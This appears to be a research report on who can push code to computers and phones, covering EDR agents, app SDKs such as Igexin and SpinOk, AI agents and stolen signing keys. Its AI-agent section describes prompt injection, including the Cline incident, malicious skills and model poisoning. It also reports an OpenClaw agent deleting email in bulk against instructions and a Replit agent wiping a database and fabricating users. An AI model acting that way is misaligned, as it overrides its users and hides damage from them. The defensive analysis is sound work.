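Federal agencies don't all use the same security agent. A CISA programme offers them monitoring tools at reduced cost, but they may choose others, as GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) explains. This variety limits how many agencies an intruder at one security vendor could reach. CISA also wants standing access to these agents to look for attackers across the whole government. By March 2025 it had fully connected five of the large agencies and partly connected another five, but it had no power to compel the rest to connect.

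How far this access would centralise the authority to push code depends on the permissions each agency grants. CISA's staff can't change anything on the machines if they can only read alerts, but if they can also run commands, one organisation could act on machines protected by several vendors. Agencies have meanwhile been installing more EDR agents. MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment* quotes the programme's manager, Matt House, as saying in June 2026 that CISA had completed its efforts to help agencies deploy them.

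The American results are a poor guide to other governments. France's Gendarmerie has long used its own version of Linux on most of its computers, and many Chinese state bodies use domestic Linux systems. Microsoft's Windows update channel can't reach those machines, but their Linux suppliers have their own channels.

### Counting the organisations behind one laptop

Suppose a medium-sized company gives an employee a Dell laptop running Windows. The company manages it with Intune, protects it with CrowdStrike Falcon and uses TeamViewer for support. The employee works in Microsoft 365, reads documents in Acrobat Reader, browses with Chrome and holds meetings in Teams and Zoom. In the table, we assume the company installed all these programs for every user of the machine and kept their updaters.

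| Organisation | Programs assumed | Highest privilege | Can the employer delay updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Windows, Edge, Microsoft 365, Teams, Intune | Kernel | Mostly, but not changes on Intune's own servers |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | Kernel | Yes |
| Dell | Updater for drivers and firmware | Firmware, beneath the operating system | Yes |
| Google | Chrome | Administrator | Yes |
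| Adobe | Acrobat Reader | Administrator | Yes |
| Zoom | Zoom | Administrator | Yes, until Zoom refuses the old version |
| TeamViewer | TeamViewer | Administrator | Yes, for new versions |
| The employer | Its Intune administrator account | Administrator | It sets the timing itself |

Seven suppliers and the employer can each run code on this laptop. That count of eight leaves out companies such as Intel that write drivers but normally rely on Dell or Microsoft to deliver them. It also leaves out anyone whose code the seven suppliers build into their own programs.

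Small changes in the assumptions alter the total. If the company replaced Falcon with Microsoft's agent, the total would fall to seven, and Microsoft would own six of the eleven products. If it kept Falcon and hired one outside firm to respond to attacks and another to run Intune, the total would rise to ten. Removing Zoom and TeamViewer would leave two fewer organisations with administrator rights, but Microsoft could still push code to every laptop in the company.

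The list could be much longer for a programmer's laptop. Visual Studio Code itself would add nobody, because Microsoft is already on the list, but ten extensions by ten outside developers would raise the total from eight to eighteen. Some may be individuals working in their spare time, without the release checks that a company like Mozilla can run.

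## How does one supplier's code come to run in thousands of phone apps?

A phone app usually contains code from several companies besides the one named in the app store. Much of it comes in software development kits (SDKs), ready-made packages that app makers build into their products instead of writing common functions themselves. A free game might use one SDK to show advertisements, another to count how many players finish each level and a third to report crashes. Other SDKs take payments or let people log in with an existing account from another service.

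Users rarely know which SDKs an app contains, because an SDK has no icon or update notice. App makers choose the SDKs but often know little about them. Many suppliers deliver compiled code that is hard to read, and a small firm has no time to inspect every release. Some app makers don't know who the supplier is. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, removed a notification SDK called Pushwoosh from its apps after learning that its supplier was Russian.

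App makers may also have no alternative to using a supplier's code. A developer quoted in *Another Facebook SDK Crash* (2020) complained that Facebook required any app offering Facebook login to use its official SDK. Rodriguez, Calandrino and colleagues (2025), who examined the privacy settings in Facebook's Android SDKs and how app makers used them, say earlier research often traced privacy problems in apps to such outside code.

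### New versions, settings and downloaded code

An SDK supplier can change almost anything by releasing a new version, but the new code reaches phones only after each app maker builds it into an update and sends that through the app store. Some do this within days, others take months, and abandoned apps never get the new version. A hostile version would spread just as unevenly, which would give researchers time to notice it, but it would reach users inside a genuine, signed update.

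Suppliers can also change an SDK's behaviour from their own servers, without involving the app maker. Most SDKs fetch remote settings when the app starts, much as Chrome does. Some have also downloaded new program code, which gives the supplier push authority over every app that contains the SDK.

Both major phone systems can load extra code while an app is running, as *Mobile App Rewrites via Dual Boot* (2026) explains. On iPhones, this code normally has to be in the app when Apple reviews it, because the system will not run machine code without a valid signature. Android will run code that an app downloads from elsewhere, so the restriction there depends more on Google's rules and how well Google enforces them.

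### The Facebook failures of 2020

At about 6:30 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2020, many unrelated iPhone apps began to crash as soon as people opened them. They included Spotify, TikTok, Pinterest, Venmo, DoorDash and Walmart, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook software change breaks popular iOS apps such as Spotify and TikTok* (2020). All of them contained Facebook's SDK, which app makers use for login, analytics and advertising. The SDK contacted Facebook's servers when an app opened, so the apps crashed even for people who had never logged in with Facebook.

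The apps themselves had not changed, although some reports blamed a new version of the SDK. *The big Facebook crash of 2020*, a developer's account written the next day, attributes the crashes to bad data from Facebook's server. Pixel Envy's *The Problem of Third-Party SDK Creep* quotes another developer, Steven Troughton-Smith, who explained that the server had sent something like a plain yes or no where the SDK expected a structured set of values. The SDK could not handle this data, and its failure crashed the whole app.

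Salman reports in *Facebook SDK Bug Broke Several Popular iOS Apps Like Spotify, TikTok, More* that the trouble lasted more than three hours. Crashlytics, which collects crash reports for app makers, received so many that it stopped processing those from iPhones about half an hour after the failure began, according to a notice reproduced in *Facebook SDK Causes Crashes* (2020).

It happened again on the night of 9 July, under almost exactly the same circumstances, according to 9to5Mac. This time the affected apps included the navigation app Waze. Gizmodo Australia reported that Spotify would open if the phone was in airplane mode with Wi-Fi off, but crashed again once the phone reconnected. Facebook apologised and blamed "a code change", according to The Washington Times (2020).

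Facebook ended the second failure by correcting its server. Sentry's *Crash by API*, an analysis by a company that sells error-tracking tools, warned that the faulty code was still in the SDK and that the same bad data would crash the apps again. In its release notes, Facebook said that version 7.0.1, out by 23 June, had fixed the handling of bad server data, and urged app makers to upgrade. Either the fix was incomplete or many of the apps that crashed in July still had an older version. The second would be unsurprising, since some app makers take months to ship a new version of an SDK.

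The failures showed that Facebook's server could disable many other companies' apps within minutes, and that those companies could do little about it. Sentry suggested that app makers add a remote switch of their own to turn off a failing SDK, but warned that the switch could fail in the same way. Facebook's server had sent only data, as in CrowdStrike's 2024 outage, so the failures don't show that Facebook could run any program it liked inside Spotify.

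### What the sandbox and the store rules prevent

The sandbox separates apps from one another, but it doesn't separate an SDK from the app that contains it. The SDK can normally use every permission the user has given the app and read every file the app has stored. That could include the user's pictures in a photo editor, but might be almost nothing in a torch app. An SDK in ten apps on the same phone has ten sets of permissions, and its supplier can combine what it learns from each. The SDK still can't open other apps' private files, replace other apps or change the operating system.

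Google tried running advertising SDKs in a separate process from their host apps, without the apps' permissions. The design did not cover login SDKs, which exchange too much data with the app to be isolated as easily. In October 2025, Google announced that it was abandoning the project.

The sandbox also fails if the code can exploit a flaw in the operating system. McAfee's *Operation NoVoice* describes more than 50 malicious apps on Google Play that tried to do this and were downloaded at least 2.3 million times. When an app succeeded, the attackers gained full control of the phone and could insert their own code into every app the user opened, including WhatsApp. On phones with Android 7 or older, even a factory reset did not remove the malware.

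Both stores restrict what an app may download after review. Apple requires apps to be self-contained and forbids them to download code that adds or changes features. Google forbids apps distributed through Play to download executable code from anywhere else. Both make exceptions for some code that runs inside a browser window or another interpreter, such as the JavaScript in a web page, because many apps need it to display web content. Both also generally allow remote settings, since nearly every large app depends on them.

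These rules are hard to enforce through review alone. An app may pass every inspection if a supplier's server sends harmful code only months after the review, or only to some phones.

### Documented abuse

Igexin, a Chinese advertising SDK, is the clearest example of downloaded code. Lookout's *Igexin Advertising Network Put User Privacy at Risk* (2017) reports that researchers at the security firm saw an app fetch large encrypted files from Igexin's server. Some versions of the SDK unpacked such files and ran them as plug-ins. Neither the app maker nor the user had any control over what the plug-ins did, and only Android's permissions limited them. The worst behaviour Lookout saw was the copying of call records, with the time and number of each call. It thought many app makers had probably been unaware that their apps could leak this kind of data. Lookout had not confirmed that every app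 with the SDK had downloaded spying code, but Igexin could have sent it whenever it wanted. After Lookout's report to Google, the apps disappeared from Play or returned in cleaned-up versions. (CyberScoop's *Chinese ad platform secretly stole phone data from Android devices* later added comments from Igexin.)

SpinOk, a marketing SDK that offered mini-games and prize draws, displayed advertisements as web pages and gave the JavaScript in those pages unusual powers, according to Doctor Web's *Android apps containing SpinOk module with spyware features installed over 421,000,000 times* (2023). A page could list and copy the files the app had access to, and read or replace the contents of the clipboard. Whoever controlled the advertisements could therefore collect files by editing a web page, without needing a plug-in. SpinOk's supplier contacted Doctor Web after the report and released a version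 without these features.

The third case, Goldoson, relied on remote settings. It was a code library in popular South Korean apps, including a cinema chain's and a widely used navigation service. Ryu explains in *Goldoson* that the library collected location data and lists of installed apps, and loaded advertisements in a hidden window to earn money from fake views. Settings from a server controlled which of these functions ran and how often. Android's permissions limited the library somewhat, because only about 10% of the apps had the permission that recent versions of Android require for a full list of the other apps on the phone. Google told the app makers that they were breaking its rules, and they either removed the library or had their apps removed from the store.

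iPhone apps have not been immune. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026) cites research by the security firm Snyk on an advertising SDK from a company called Mintegral, which Snyk found in more than 1,200 iPhone apps with 300 million downloads a month. Snyk called the code malicious; Mintegral denied it.

In 2015, XcodeGhost reached even more apps by a related route. Developers use a program called Xcode to build apps for Apple's devices. SecurityWeek describes how someone circulated altered copies of Xcode that added malicious code to whatever a developer built. App makers who use an SDK choose to include another company's code, but these developers didn't know they were including any, and Apple's review let infected apps into its store.

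The largest recent cases involve residential proxies, services that route customers' internet traffic through other people's homes to hide where it comes from. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, which it considered one of the biggest. The Hacker News (2026) reported that IPIDEA's operators controlled four SDKs and paid app makers for each download of an app that contained one. According to a Google statement reported by SecurityWeek, many of the apps did not tell users that their phones would join the network. Android's sandbox was little help, because relaying traffic needs little more than an internet connection, which Android gives apps without asking the user. Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, automatically removed the apps from certified phones. IPIDEA's spokesperson admitted to "relatively aggressive" expansion but said the company opposed illegal conduct.

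In July Google acted against another network, NetNut, whose SDKs ran mainly on smart TVs and streaming boxes. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) warns that attackers can use such a device to reach others on the same home network. The sandbox protects the other apps on a device but not the printers or laptops that share its network.

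| Case | Apps affected | Reported reach | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XcodeGhost, 2015 | Over 2,500 | 128 million | Apple customers | Vice |
| Igexin, 2017 | Over 500 | Over 100 million | Downloads | Lookout |
| SpinOk, 2023 | 101 | At least 421 million | Downloads | Doctor Web |
| Goldoson, 2023 | Over 60 | Over 100 million | Downloads | Ryu |
| IPIDEA, 2026 | About 600 on Android | Over 9 million at its peak | Android phones | TechSpot |
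| NetNut, 2026 | No figure | At least 2 million | Devices | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

### Why downloads overstate devices

Most of these figures count downloads, and the number of phones was certainly lower. One person may install several affected apps, reinstall one on a new phone, or delete one after a day. Goldoson's 100 million downloads came mostly from South Korea, which has about 52 million people.

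XcodeGhost is unusual because Apple counted both customers and downloads, in emails that became public during its court case with the games company Epic. Vice reports that the 128 million customers had made 203 million downloads, or about 1.6 each. China accounted for 55% of the customers and 66% of the downloads. That is about 1.9 downloads per customer there and 1.2 elsewhere, so no single ratio for converting downloads to customers would work for every country.

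An app's download total also includes people who never had the affected version. Five of the 101 SpinOk apps account for at least 350 million of the 421 million downloads. One of the five, the file-sharing app Zapya, had at least 100 million downloads, but only a few of its versions contained SpinOk. Zapya's maker had already removed SpinOk when Doctor Web published its report.

Adding up installs across many apps can produce impossible totals. *Your Signal, Their Data* (2025) examined 52 SDKs that can detect nearby Bluetooth or Wi-Fi transmitters and found them in 9,976 apps "collectively installed on 55B devices". That would be almost seven devices for every person on earth, so the figure must be a sum of installs. The paper also gives 72 billion installs for the apps with Wi-Fi SDKs, but these are only 17% of the 9,976 apps, so their installs should not exceed the total for all of them.

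TechSpot's *Google dismantles massive proxy network* reports an estimated 9 million phones in IPIDEA's network. That is probably closer to the number an attacker could use than the download totals for Igexin and SpinOk are, because it counts phones in the network rather than downloads. It is also far smaller than those totals, although IPIDEA's SDKs were in more apps than Igexin's or SpinOk's. Many of those apps may have been less popular.

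### Which SDKs are most common?

Researchers measure how widespread an SDK is by scanning apps for traces of its code. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026) compared its results for 21 common tracking SDKs with those of Exodus Privacy, a French non-profit that does similar scans. Nine were among the most common in both sets of results. Four are Google's (AdMob, Tag Manager, Firebase Analytics and Google Analytics), and the other five are Facebook Ads, AppLovin, OneSignal, ironSource and IAB Open Measurement.

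The two sources differed by an average of 7.66 percentage points per SDK, so an SDK listed in 20% of apps by one might well be listed in 12% or 28% by the other. They agree more closely on which SDKs are most common than on the share of apps that use each one.

Google's overall lead is much larger than that margin. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* cites Jennifer Pybus and Mark Coté, who reported in 2024 that 93% of mobile apps contained a Google SDK. They also gave an industry average of 18 SDKs per app, but that number may be old, since SafeDK published an average of 18.2 for Android in 2017. A 2018 study, cited in Kaltheuner and Weatherhead's talk *How Facebook tracks users on Android*, found that 42.55% of free apps on Google Play could share data with Facebook.

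These percentages are shares of the apps in a store, most of which have few users. An SDK in 5% of apps could be on most phones if those include the popular ones, far more than an SDK that is in 30% of apps but mainly ones few people install. A scan also can't show whether the supplier can send the SDK new code or only settings.

Google's SDKs add little to its power over most Android phones, where it can already replace apps through Play and update parts of the system. They matter more on iPhones, because they put Google's code inside other companies' apps on devices that Apple otherwise controls. AppLovin and OneSignal run neither an operating system nor a major app store, so SDKs are their main way to get code onto phones. Few people whose phones run that code have heard of either company.

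## Are AI assistants and agents a new kind of push channel?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands on a user's computer. The companies behind agents reach a machine more directly than an SDK supplier does, because people install the agents themselves and let them act, while an SDK supplier needs an app maker to build its code into a product.

Most agents on a PC have two parts. An ordinary program runs on the PC, while the model, the trained AI system that works out what to do, usually runs in a data centre. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a test is failing. The program sends the request and some of the project's files to the model. The model may reply with a command, such as one to run the test and show the error. The program runs the command and sends back the output, and the model replies with another command. This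 can go on for dozens of rounds. Some people approve each command, while others let the agent run them all.

An expert with enough time could list what a word processor can do by reading its code. Reading an agent's code would reveal much less, because the model writes the commands while the agent is running. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) calls agents' behaviour "dynamic and often generated at runtime". IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that anything an agent starts on Windows normally inherits the permissions of the account that launched the agent. An unrestricted agent's commands therefore have the same rights as an ordinary desktop program.

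### Four ways an agent's behaviour can change

An update to the program on the user's machine works much like a Firefox update. It usually leaves a signed file on the disk, which a researcher can compare with the old one.

The developer can also switch to a different model, or rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, without sending any file to the user. Microsoft designs its products to make such switches easy. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that "every model is substitutable" and that millions of developers had used one of its new models in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. A new model can produce any command the agent's permissions allow, whereas Chrome's remote settings, which also come from a server, can only turn on features already in the browser.

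If the agent's developer rents the model from another company, that company can change the agent's behaviour as well. Someone who tampered with the model during training could also change it. Researchers at Microsoft have described how poisoned training data, or a poisoned saved copy of a model, can make a coding agent run hostile code. Nobody can reliably tell how a model will behave by inspecting the billions of numbers in its file.

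Plug-ins and skills are a third route. A skill is a package that gives an agent instructions, and sometimes code, for a new task. Skills are popular with users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, manages email and calendars, starts programs and can act without being asked. Its users download skills from a public collection called ClawHub. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an experiment in which Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, showed how easily someone could attack OpenClaw users through ClawHub. A skill does leave a file to inspect, but a harmful one may be written in plain English, with no code for a virus scanner to recognise.

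The last route is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakenly follows instructions in something it reads, such as an email, a web page or a hidden line in a document. This works because the model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The agent's developer can make the attack harder but cannot control who tries it.

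| What changes | Who controls it | What an investigator could examine |
|---|---|---|
| The program on the machine | The agent's developer | Usually a signed file |
| The model or its standing instructions | The developer and any outside model supplier | Nothing on the machine except a log of the agent's actions, if it keeps one |
| A plug-in or skill | Its author, after the user installs it | A file, often unsigned |
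| Text the agent reads | Whoever wrote the text | The text, unless the attacker has removed it, and any log |

Program updates and server changes give an agent's developer push authority over every copy, provided users let the agent act without approving each step. A skill's author has similar authority over a smaller group if the skill updates itself. Prompt injection reaches only the agents that happen to read the injected text, although many might read the same popular page.

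An agent can also start behaving differently when nobody has changed anything. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, told OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long conversation to save space.

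### What has gone wrong so far

The Cline incident of early 2026 combined several of these routes. Cline is an AI coding assistant, and its developers used another AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, where they kept their code. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing a report. Krebs on Security cites an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, which found that on 28 January an attacker filed a report with an instruction hidden in its title. After exploiting several more weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into Cline's nightly release process, and it went out as an official update. The update put OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines whose owners had not asked for it.

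Cline's users received a bad update through the normal channel, much as SolarWinds customers once did. The new element was a prompt injection at the supplier, where a sentence in a public report set off an agent with access to the release process. Grith complained that developers had trusted Cline to act for them, and Cline had in effect passed that trust to an agent those developers had never evaluated.

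Attackers have also targeted the software that connects programs to AI models. Microsoft has analysed a tampered release of one such package, LiteLLM, which stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed it. OpenClaw users have exposed their own agents without any attack on a supplier. O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Through a badly configured one, a stranger could read the agent's stored passwords, send messages as its owner and alter what the owner saw.

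Other failures involved no attacker. HotHardware's *Microsoft Warns Windows 11 AI Agents May Hallucinate Or Even Install Malware* reports that in 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database that its user had told it not to touch, then replaced the data with thousands of invented users. Google's Gemini CLI destroyed files while reorganising folders because it moved them to a folder that did not exist. A user also claimed that Antigravity, another Google coding tool, had erased an entire drive. Each account concerns one user or project, so together they provide little evidence of what a hostile model could do to many machines, but they show that an agent's ordinary permissions are enough to cause serious damage.

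### How many machines have an agent?

A chatbot in a browser tab can't open files or run commands on the user's computer, although the user may follow its bad advice. The huge user counts of chat services therefore don't measure their push authority.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, is harder to classify. It had over 20 million paid one-person licences in April 2026 and over 30 million in July. Directions on Microsoft (2026) puts the July figure at roughly 7% of Microsoft 365's commercial customers. Collab365's *Microsoft issues security rules for AI agents that can now send emails* reports that Copilot can draft and send email, create documents and change calendar entries. In April Microsoft also made Agent Mode, in which Copilot carries out longer edits itself, the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. None of these abilities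 amounts to running arbitrary commands on the user's laptop. The licence figures show how many people's mail and documents Copilot might affect, which could matter a great deal to an employer, but they don't belong in a count of machines on which an agent can run code.

Coding agents do run commands. Microsoft reported 50 million GitHub Copilot users in July. It did not say how many were active or how many let the tool do more than suggest lines of code, so Copilot can probably run commands on far fewer than 50 million machines. Even if every user let the agent run freely on a separate Windows PC, those PCs would be only about 3% of the 1.6 billion Windows devices in use.

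Microsoft's largest agent figure is even less useful here. Companies use its Agent 365 product to keep track of their agents, and the number registered grew from nearly 40 million in July to over 50 million by October, according to Mint's *Microsoft posts blockbuster quarterly results riding on AI boom*. But in early October Microsoft still described Agent 365's controls for agents on people's own PCs as coming soon, so most of the registered agents probably run on servers. A single company can also register thousands of agents.

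OpenClaw has no official installation count. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported "millions of installations" within days of the project's rise to fame in January 2026, but gave no method. An anonymous web page, *OpenClaw / Claude Subscriber Research Brief*, gives more than 500,000 as the best available proxy. Neither is strong evidence. Other popular numbers don't measure installations. OpenClaw gained over 199,000 GitHub stars in ten weeks (Adela, 2026, *Star History Monthly Feb 2026*), but anyone can star a project without installing it. Moltbook, a discussion site for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents registered within a week, but one person could register many. OpenClaw could plausibly be on anywhere from half a million to a few million machines, far fewer than Chrome or Windows.

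Many of these machines belong to programmers, though, and an attacker can use a programmer's laptop to get into other update channels. Microsoft says that one in three pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub now involves an agent. An attacker who could influence a widely used coding agent might reach more machines through the software it helps write than through the computers it runs on.

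Employers often don't know how many agents their staff have installed. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft announced controls that let administrators find 60 types of agent on Windows PCs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and restrict those their employer has not approved, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026). If many companies use the controls, there may be better counts of installed agents.

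### What Windows allows an agent to do

Microsoft began testing agents in Windows 11 in late 2025. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) warns that models may hallucinate, producing false or unexpected output. It also warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware.

The features were off by default, and only an administrator could turn them on, which enabled them for everyone who used the machine. Each agent got its own Windows account and desktop. Copilot Actions, the first Microsoft agent to use this setup, ran under its own account, which made its activity easier to distinguish from the user's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The agent could use programs installed for all users and could request access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop,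 Music, Pictures and Videos. In later test versions, Windows asked the user before granting that access.

These limits kept an agent away from other people's files and from administrator rights. They gave the user's own files less protection, since many people keep nearly everything in those six folders, and anyone who chose "Allow always" was not asked again unless they changed the setting. Microsoft also set a goal of having users approve every request for data and every action. PC Gamer's *Microsoft confirms that its new AI agent in Windows 11 hallucinates* called such principles aspirations, not guarantees, and doubted that typical users could judge the risk they were accepting.

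The separate account did not automatically apply to agents from other companies or to coding agents, which generally run in the user's own session. For these, Microsoft developed Execution Containers, which it previewed in June 2026 and released on 7 October. The agent's developer or the employer lists the files and network addresses that the agent may use, and Windows blocks everything else. In Microsoft's example, reposted in *Microsoft Execution Containers*, an agent updating a website may change the site's files and read the server's configuration. If it tries to change the configuration because that looks like the quickest solution, Windows stops it.

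This is a better defence than instructions to the model, because it doesn't depend on the model following them. It works whether the bad command came from a new model, a skill or a hidden line in an email. But if the developer writes the list, a hostile update from that developer could presumably request more access. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reported at the launch that employers would soon be able to impose their own limits through Intune, whatever the developer had allowed. That should close the gap on office machines but not on home ones. Developers can also run the containers in a mode that records forbidden actions without blocking them.

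Codex and GitHub Copilot worked with the containers at launch, while Anthropic's support was still to come, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026). A container also can't remove the access an agent needs for its job. A coding agent must be able to change code, so it can insert a flaw even inside a container, and that flaw can later reach the program's users.

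### Do agents add a new point of failure?

Agents arguably change little, because the same owners could already push code. Copilot doesn't technically let Microsoft do anything to a Windows PC that it couldn't already do through Windows Update, and the same is largely true of Google's agents on Android. OpenAI and Anthropic gain more, since neither controls a major operating system, but a plain chat program with an automatic updater would give them much the same access. Installing Claude Code on the office laptop described earlier would raise the number of organisations that could run code on it from eight to nine. In a well-designed container, the agent's commands would also have less privilege than Firefox's updater.

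However, one model may direct millions of agents at once. Anyone who altered that model could change all of them within minutes, without signing a file or waiting for machines to install one. The old worry about software monoculture also applies to models, because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses. Even without a break-in, text that hijacks one copy will probably hijack many others.

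The monoculture is less complete than that suggests. Microsoft says most GitHub Copilot users work with several models, and OpenClaw can run on models from different companies. Swapping models can also help a developer recover, but only after somebody has noticed the problem. However, a machine whose agent switches between three suppliers' models is exposed to all three. Two of those suppliers may have no program of their own on the machine, so they would not appear in a list of its installed software.

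On present numbers, an attacker who wanted to run code on most of the world's computers would gain far more from an operating system or browser channel, so the first argument is stronger on reach. The second is stronger on detection, because researchers can analyze a bad update years later, but a model that gave harmful commands to a few chosen users for an hour might leave only scattered logs on their machines and records on the model owner's servers.

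Both arguments are about an outsider, who would have to take over or deceive the model. A misaligned model would not need to break into anything, because it already writes the commands that its agents run. Signing keys and release approvals would not protect against this, since the commands don't go through them. The model could still do only what each agent is permitted to do, and users who approve commands one by one might catch a harmful one.

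## Can a stolen signing key replace control of a channel?

Ordinary updates, unlike an agent's commands, depend on a signing key. Someone who stole the right key could make a malicious file that millions of machines would accept as genuine. But those machines would still fetch their updates from the supplier's servers, so the thief would also need a way to get the file to each of them, which whoever controls the channel already has.

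### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since signing, but not that the key's rightful owner signed it or that the code is safe.

Windows also has to check whose key it is, and for most programs it uses a certificate to do this. A certificate is a short file in which a certificate authority, a company that checks publishers' identities, confirms that a key belongs to a named publisher. Criminals can therefore get a trusted signature without stealing a key by tricking a certificate authority into giving them a certificate.

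Software and hardware companies use different keys for different jobs, and what a thief gains depends on which one they get.

| Key | What a thief could make | What the thief would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's key and certificate | A program that appears to come from that company | A way to get the program onto each machine and start it |
| The key an updater trusts | An update that installed copies of the program accept | Control of the update servers, or of the traffic between them and the machine |
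| A phone maker's platform key | An app with system privileges on that maker's phones | A way to get the app installed |
| A firmware key | Altered firmware that the computer accepts when it starts | Usually administrator rights on the machine, or a user who installs the file |

(The key that intruders stole from Microsoft in 2023 belongs in none of these rows, because it produced login tokens and could not sign code.)

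### Why a key is not enough

To do harm, a malicious update has to reach the machine, pass the signature check and run. An updater handles all three steps for the channel owner, while a stolen key only gets the thief past the signature check.

Suppose someone copied the key Mozilla uses to sign Firefox updates. Every copy of Firefox would still download Mozilla's own files from Mozilla's server. The thief could break into that server, but that would mean taking over part of the channel. Otherwise, the thief would have to intercept each victim's connection to Mozilla and defeat its encryption. Syta and colleagues warn that a thief could use a stolen update key this way against chosen victims anywhere in the world, without the supplier knowing. This would suit a government that controls the local internet providers and wants to spy on a few people. To reach a billion machines this way, the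 thief would have to control thousands of networks in many countries.

Someone who controls the channel often doesn't need to steal the signing key, because the supplier's systems will sign whatever the build server produces. If the updater checks signatures carelessly, the attacker may not even need a valid one. Analysts disagree about whether the malicious update sent through the antivirus maker eScan's servers had a valid signature.

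### Stuxnet and Flame

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its makers wanted to sabotage industrial equipment, probably in Iran, and signed its Windows drivers with certificates stolen from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The signatures made the drivers look legitimate, but the worm did not need them to spread. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that it travelled on USB drives and across local networks by exploiting flaws in Windows. The earliest version it documents, from June 2009, had no signed drivers.

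Falliere and colleagues at the security firm Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 60% of them in Iran. They could count only machines that contacted the worm's control servers, so the true total was higher. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, later estimated it at more than 300,000.

Almost all of these infections came from versions of the worm without JMicron's signature. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) confirms that the JMicron certificate was genuine. But Kaspersky's *Myrtus and Guava, Episode 4* reports that the firm could not find any worm that carried the JMicron driver, and that its products had detected the driver only twice since 20 July. The driver reached very few computers despite its valid signature, although the certificate authority revoked the certificate within days of the driver's discovery,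 which may have cut a larger attack short.

Flame, a spying program that Kaspersky detected in May 2012, came closer to replacing control of a channel, because Windows Update installed it on some machines. Microsoft (2012) explained that a service that handled licences for remote access had been issuing certificates that could also sign code, and that it used an outdated cryptographic algorithm. To attack Windows Vista and later versions, Flame's makers had to forge a certificate with the same digital fingerprint as one Microsoft had signed, so that Microsoft's signature was valid for both. They didn't need this technique, called a collision, to attack older versions of Windows.

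When Flame was spreading, Windows Update trusted any package signed with a Microsoft certificate, even if the certificate was meant for licences. Reavey (2012) pointed out in *Security Advisory 2718704* that the attackers still had to get their package to the machine, and could impersonate Windows Update only by intercepting the connection. Flame did this from inside the victim's network. An infected computer posed as a relay for its neighbours' internet traffic and answered their update requests with a fake update, according to Kaspersky's *'Gadget' in the middle*. Even fully patched Windows 7 machines accepted the fake update.

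But Flame had to infect the first computer in each network by some other means. Kaspersky estimated that it infected 5,000 to 6,000 machines in total, an unknown share of them through fake updates. The total is small partly because Flame's makers were spying on selected targets. But to infect every Windows PC, they would have needed an already infected computer in every network, which an intruder who controlled Windows Update would not have needed.

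### Keys for phones and firmware

In November 2022 Google warned that malware makers were using ten platform certificates. *Leaked Signing Keys Are Being Used to Sign Malware* (Schneier, 2022) names Samsung, LG and MediaTek among the owners, along with smaller firms such as Szroco, which makes tablets for Walmart. A phone maker uses its platform key to sign the core "android" application. According to the Google report quoted in flyingpenguin's *Android Platform Certificates Compromised*, any other app signed with the same key can ask to run under the same identity and so get the same access to the system. The sandbox that confines ordinary apps would then offer little protection.

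However, the security firm Rapid7 points out in *Leaked Android Platform Certificates Create Risks for Users* (2022) that phone makers sign system updates with different keys, so the thieves could not use these to push malicious updates. They still had to get people to install an app. Rapid7 found that the malware was adware, which displays unwanted advertisements. It suspected that the certificates had circulated widely, since government spies would probably have used such powerful keys more discreetly. Rapid7 listed ten malicious files but did not estimate how many phones they had reached.

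In 2023, attackers published data they had stolen from MSI, a maker of PCs and motherboards. *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, reports that the data included the keys that sign firmware for 57 products. It also included keys for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a computer's firmware before running it, for 166 products (116 according to Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak*). Someone with these keys could alter the firmware and still pass the checks. Binarly thought the leak also weakened Boot Guard on devices from other makers, including Lenovo and Supermicro.

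Binarly checked the firmware files on MSI's website and found no malicious changes. It also reported no infected machines, so these product counts cover models that were vulnerable to an attack. MSI had already warned customers to download firmware only from its official site, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. The advice was sensible because a thief with MSI's keys but no access to its website might try to lure customers to a fake one.

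### Certificates obtained by fraud in 2026

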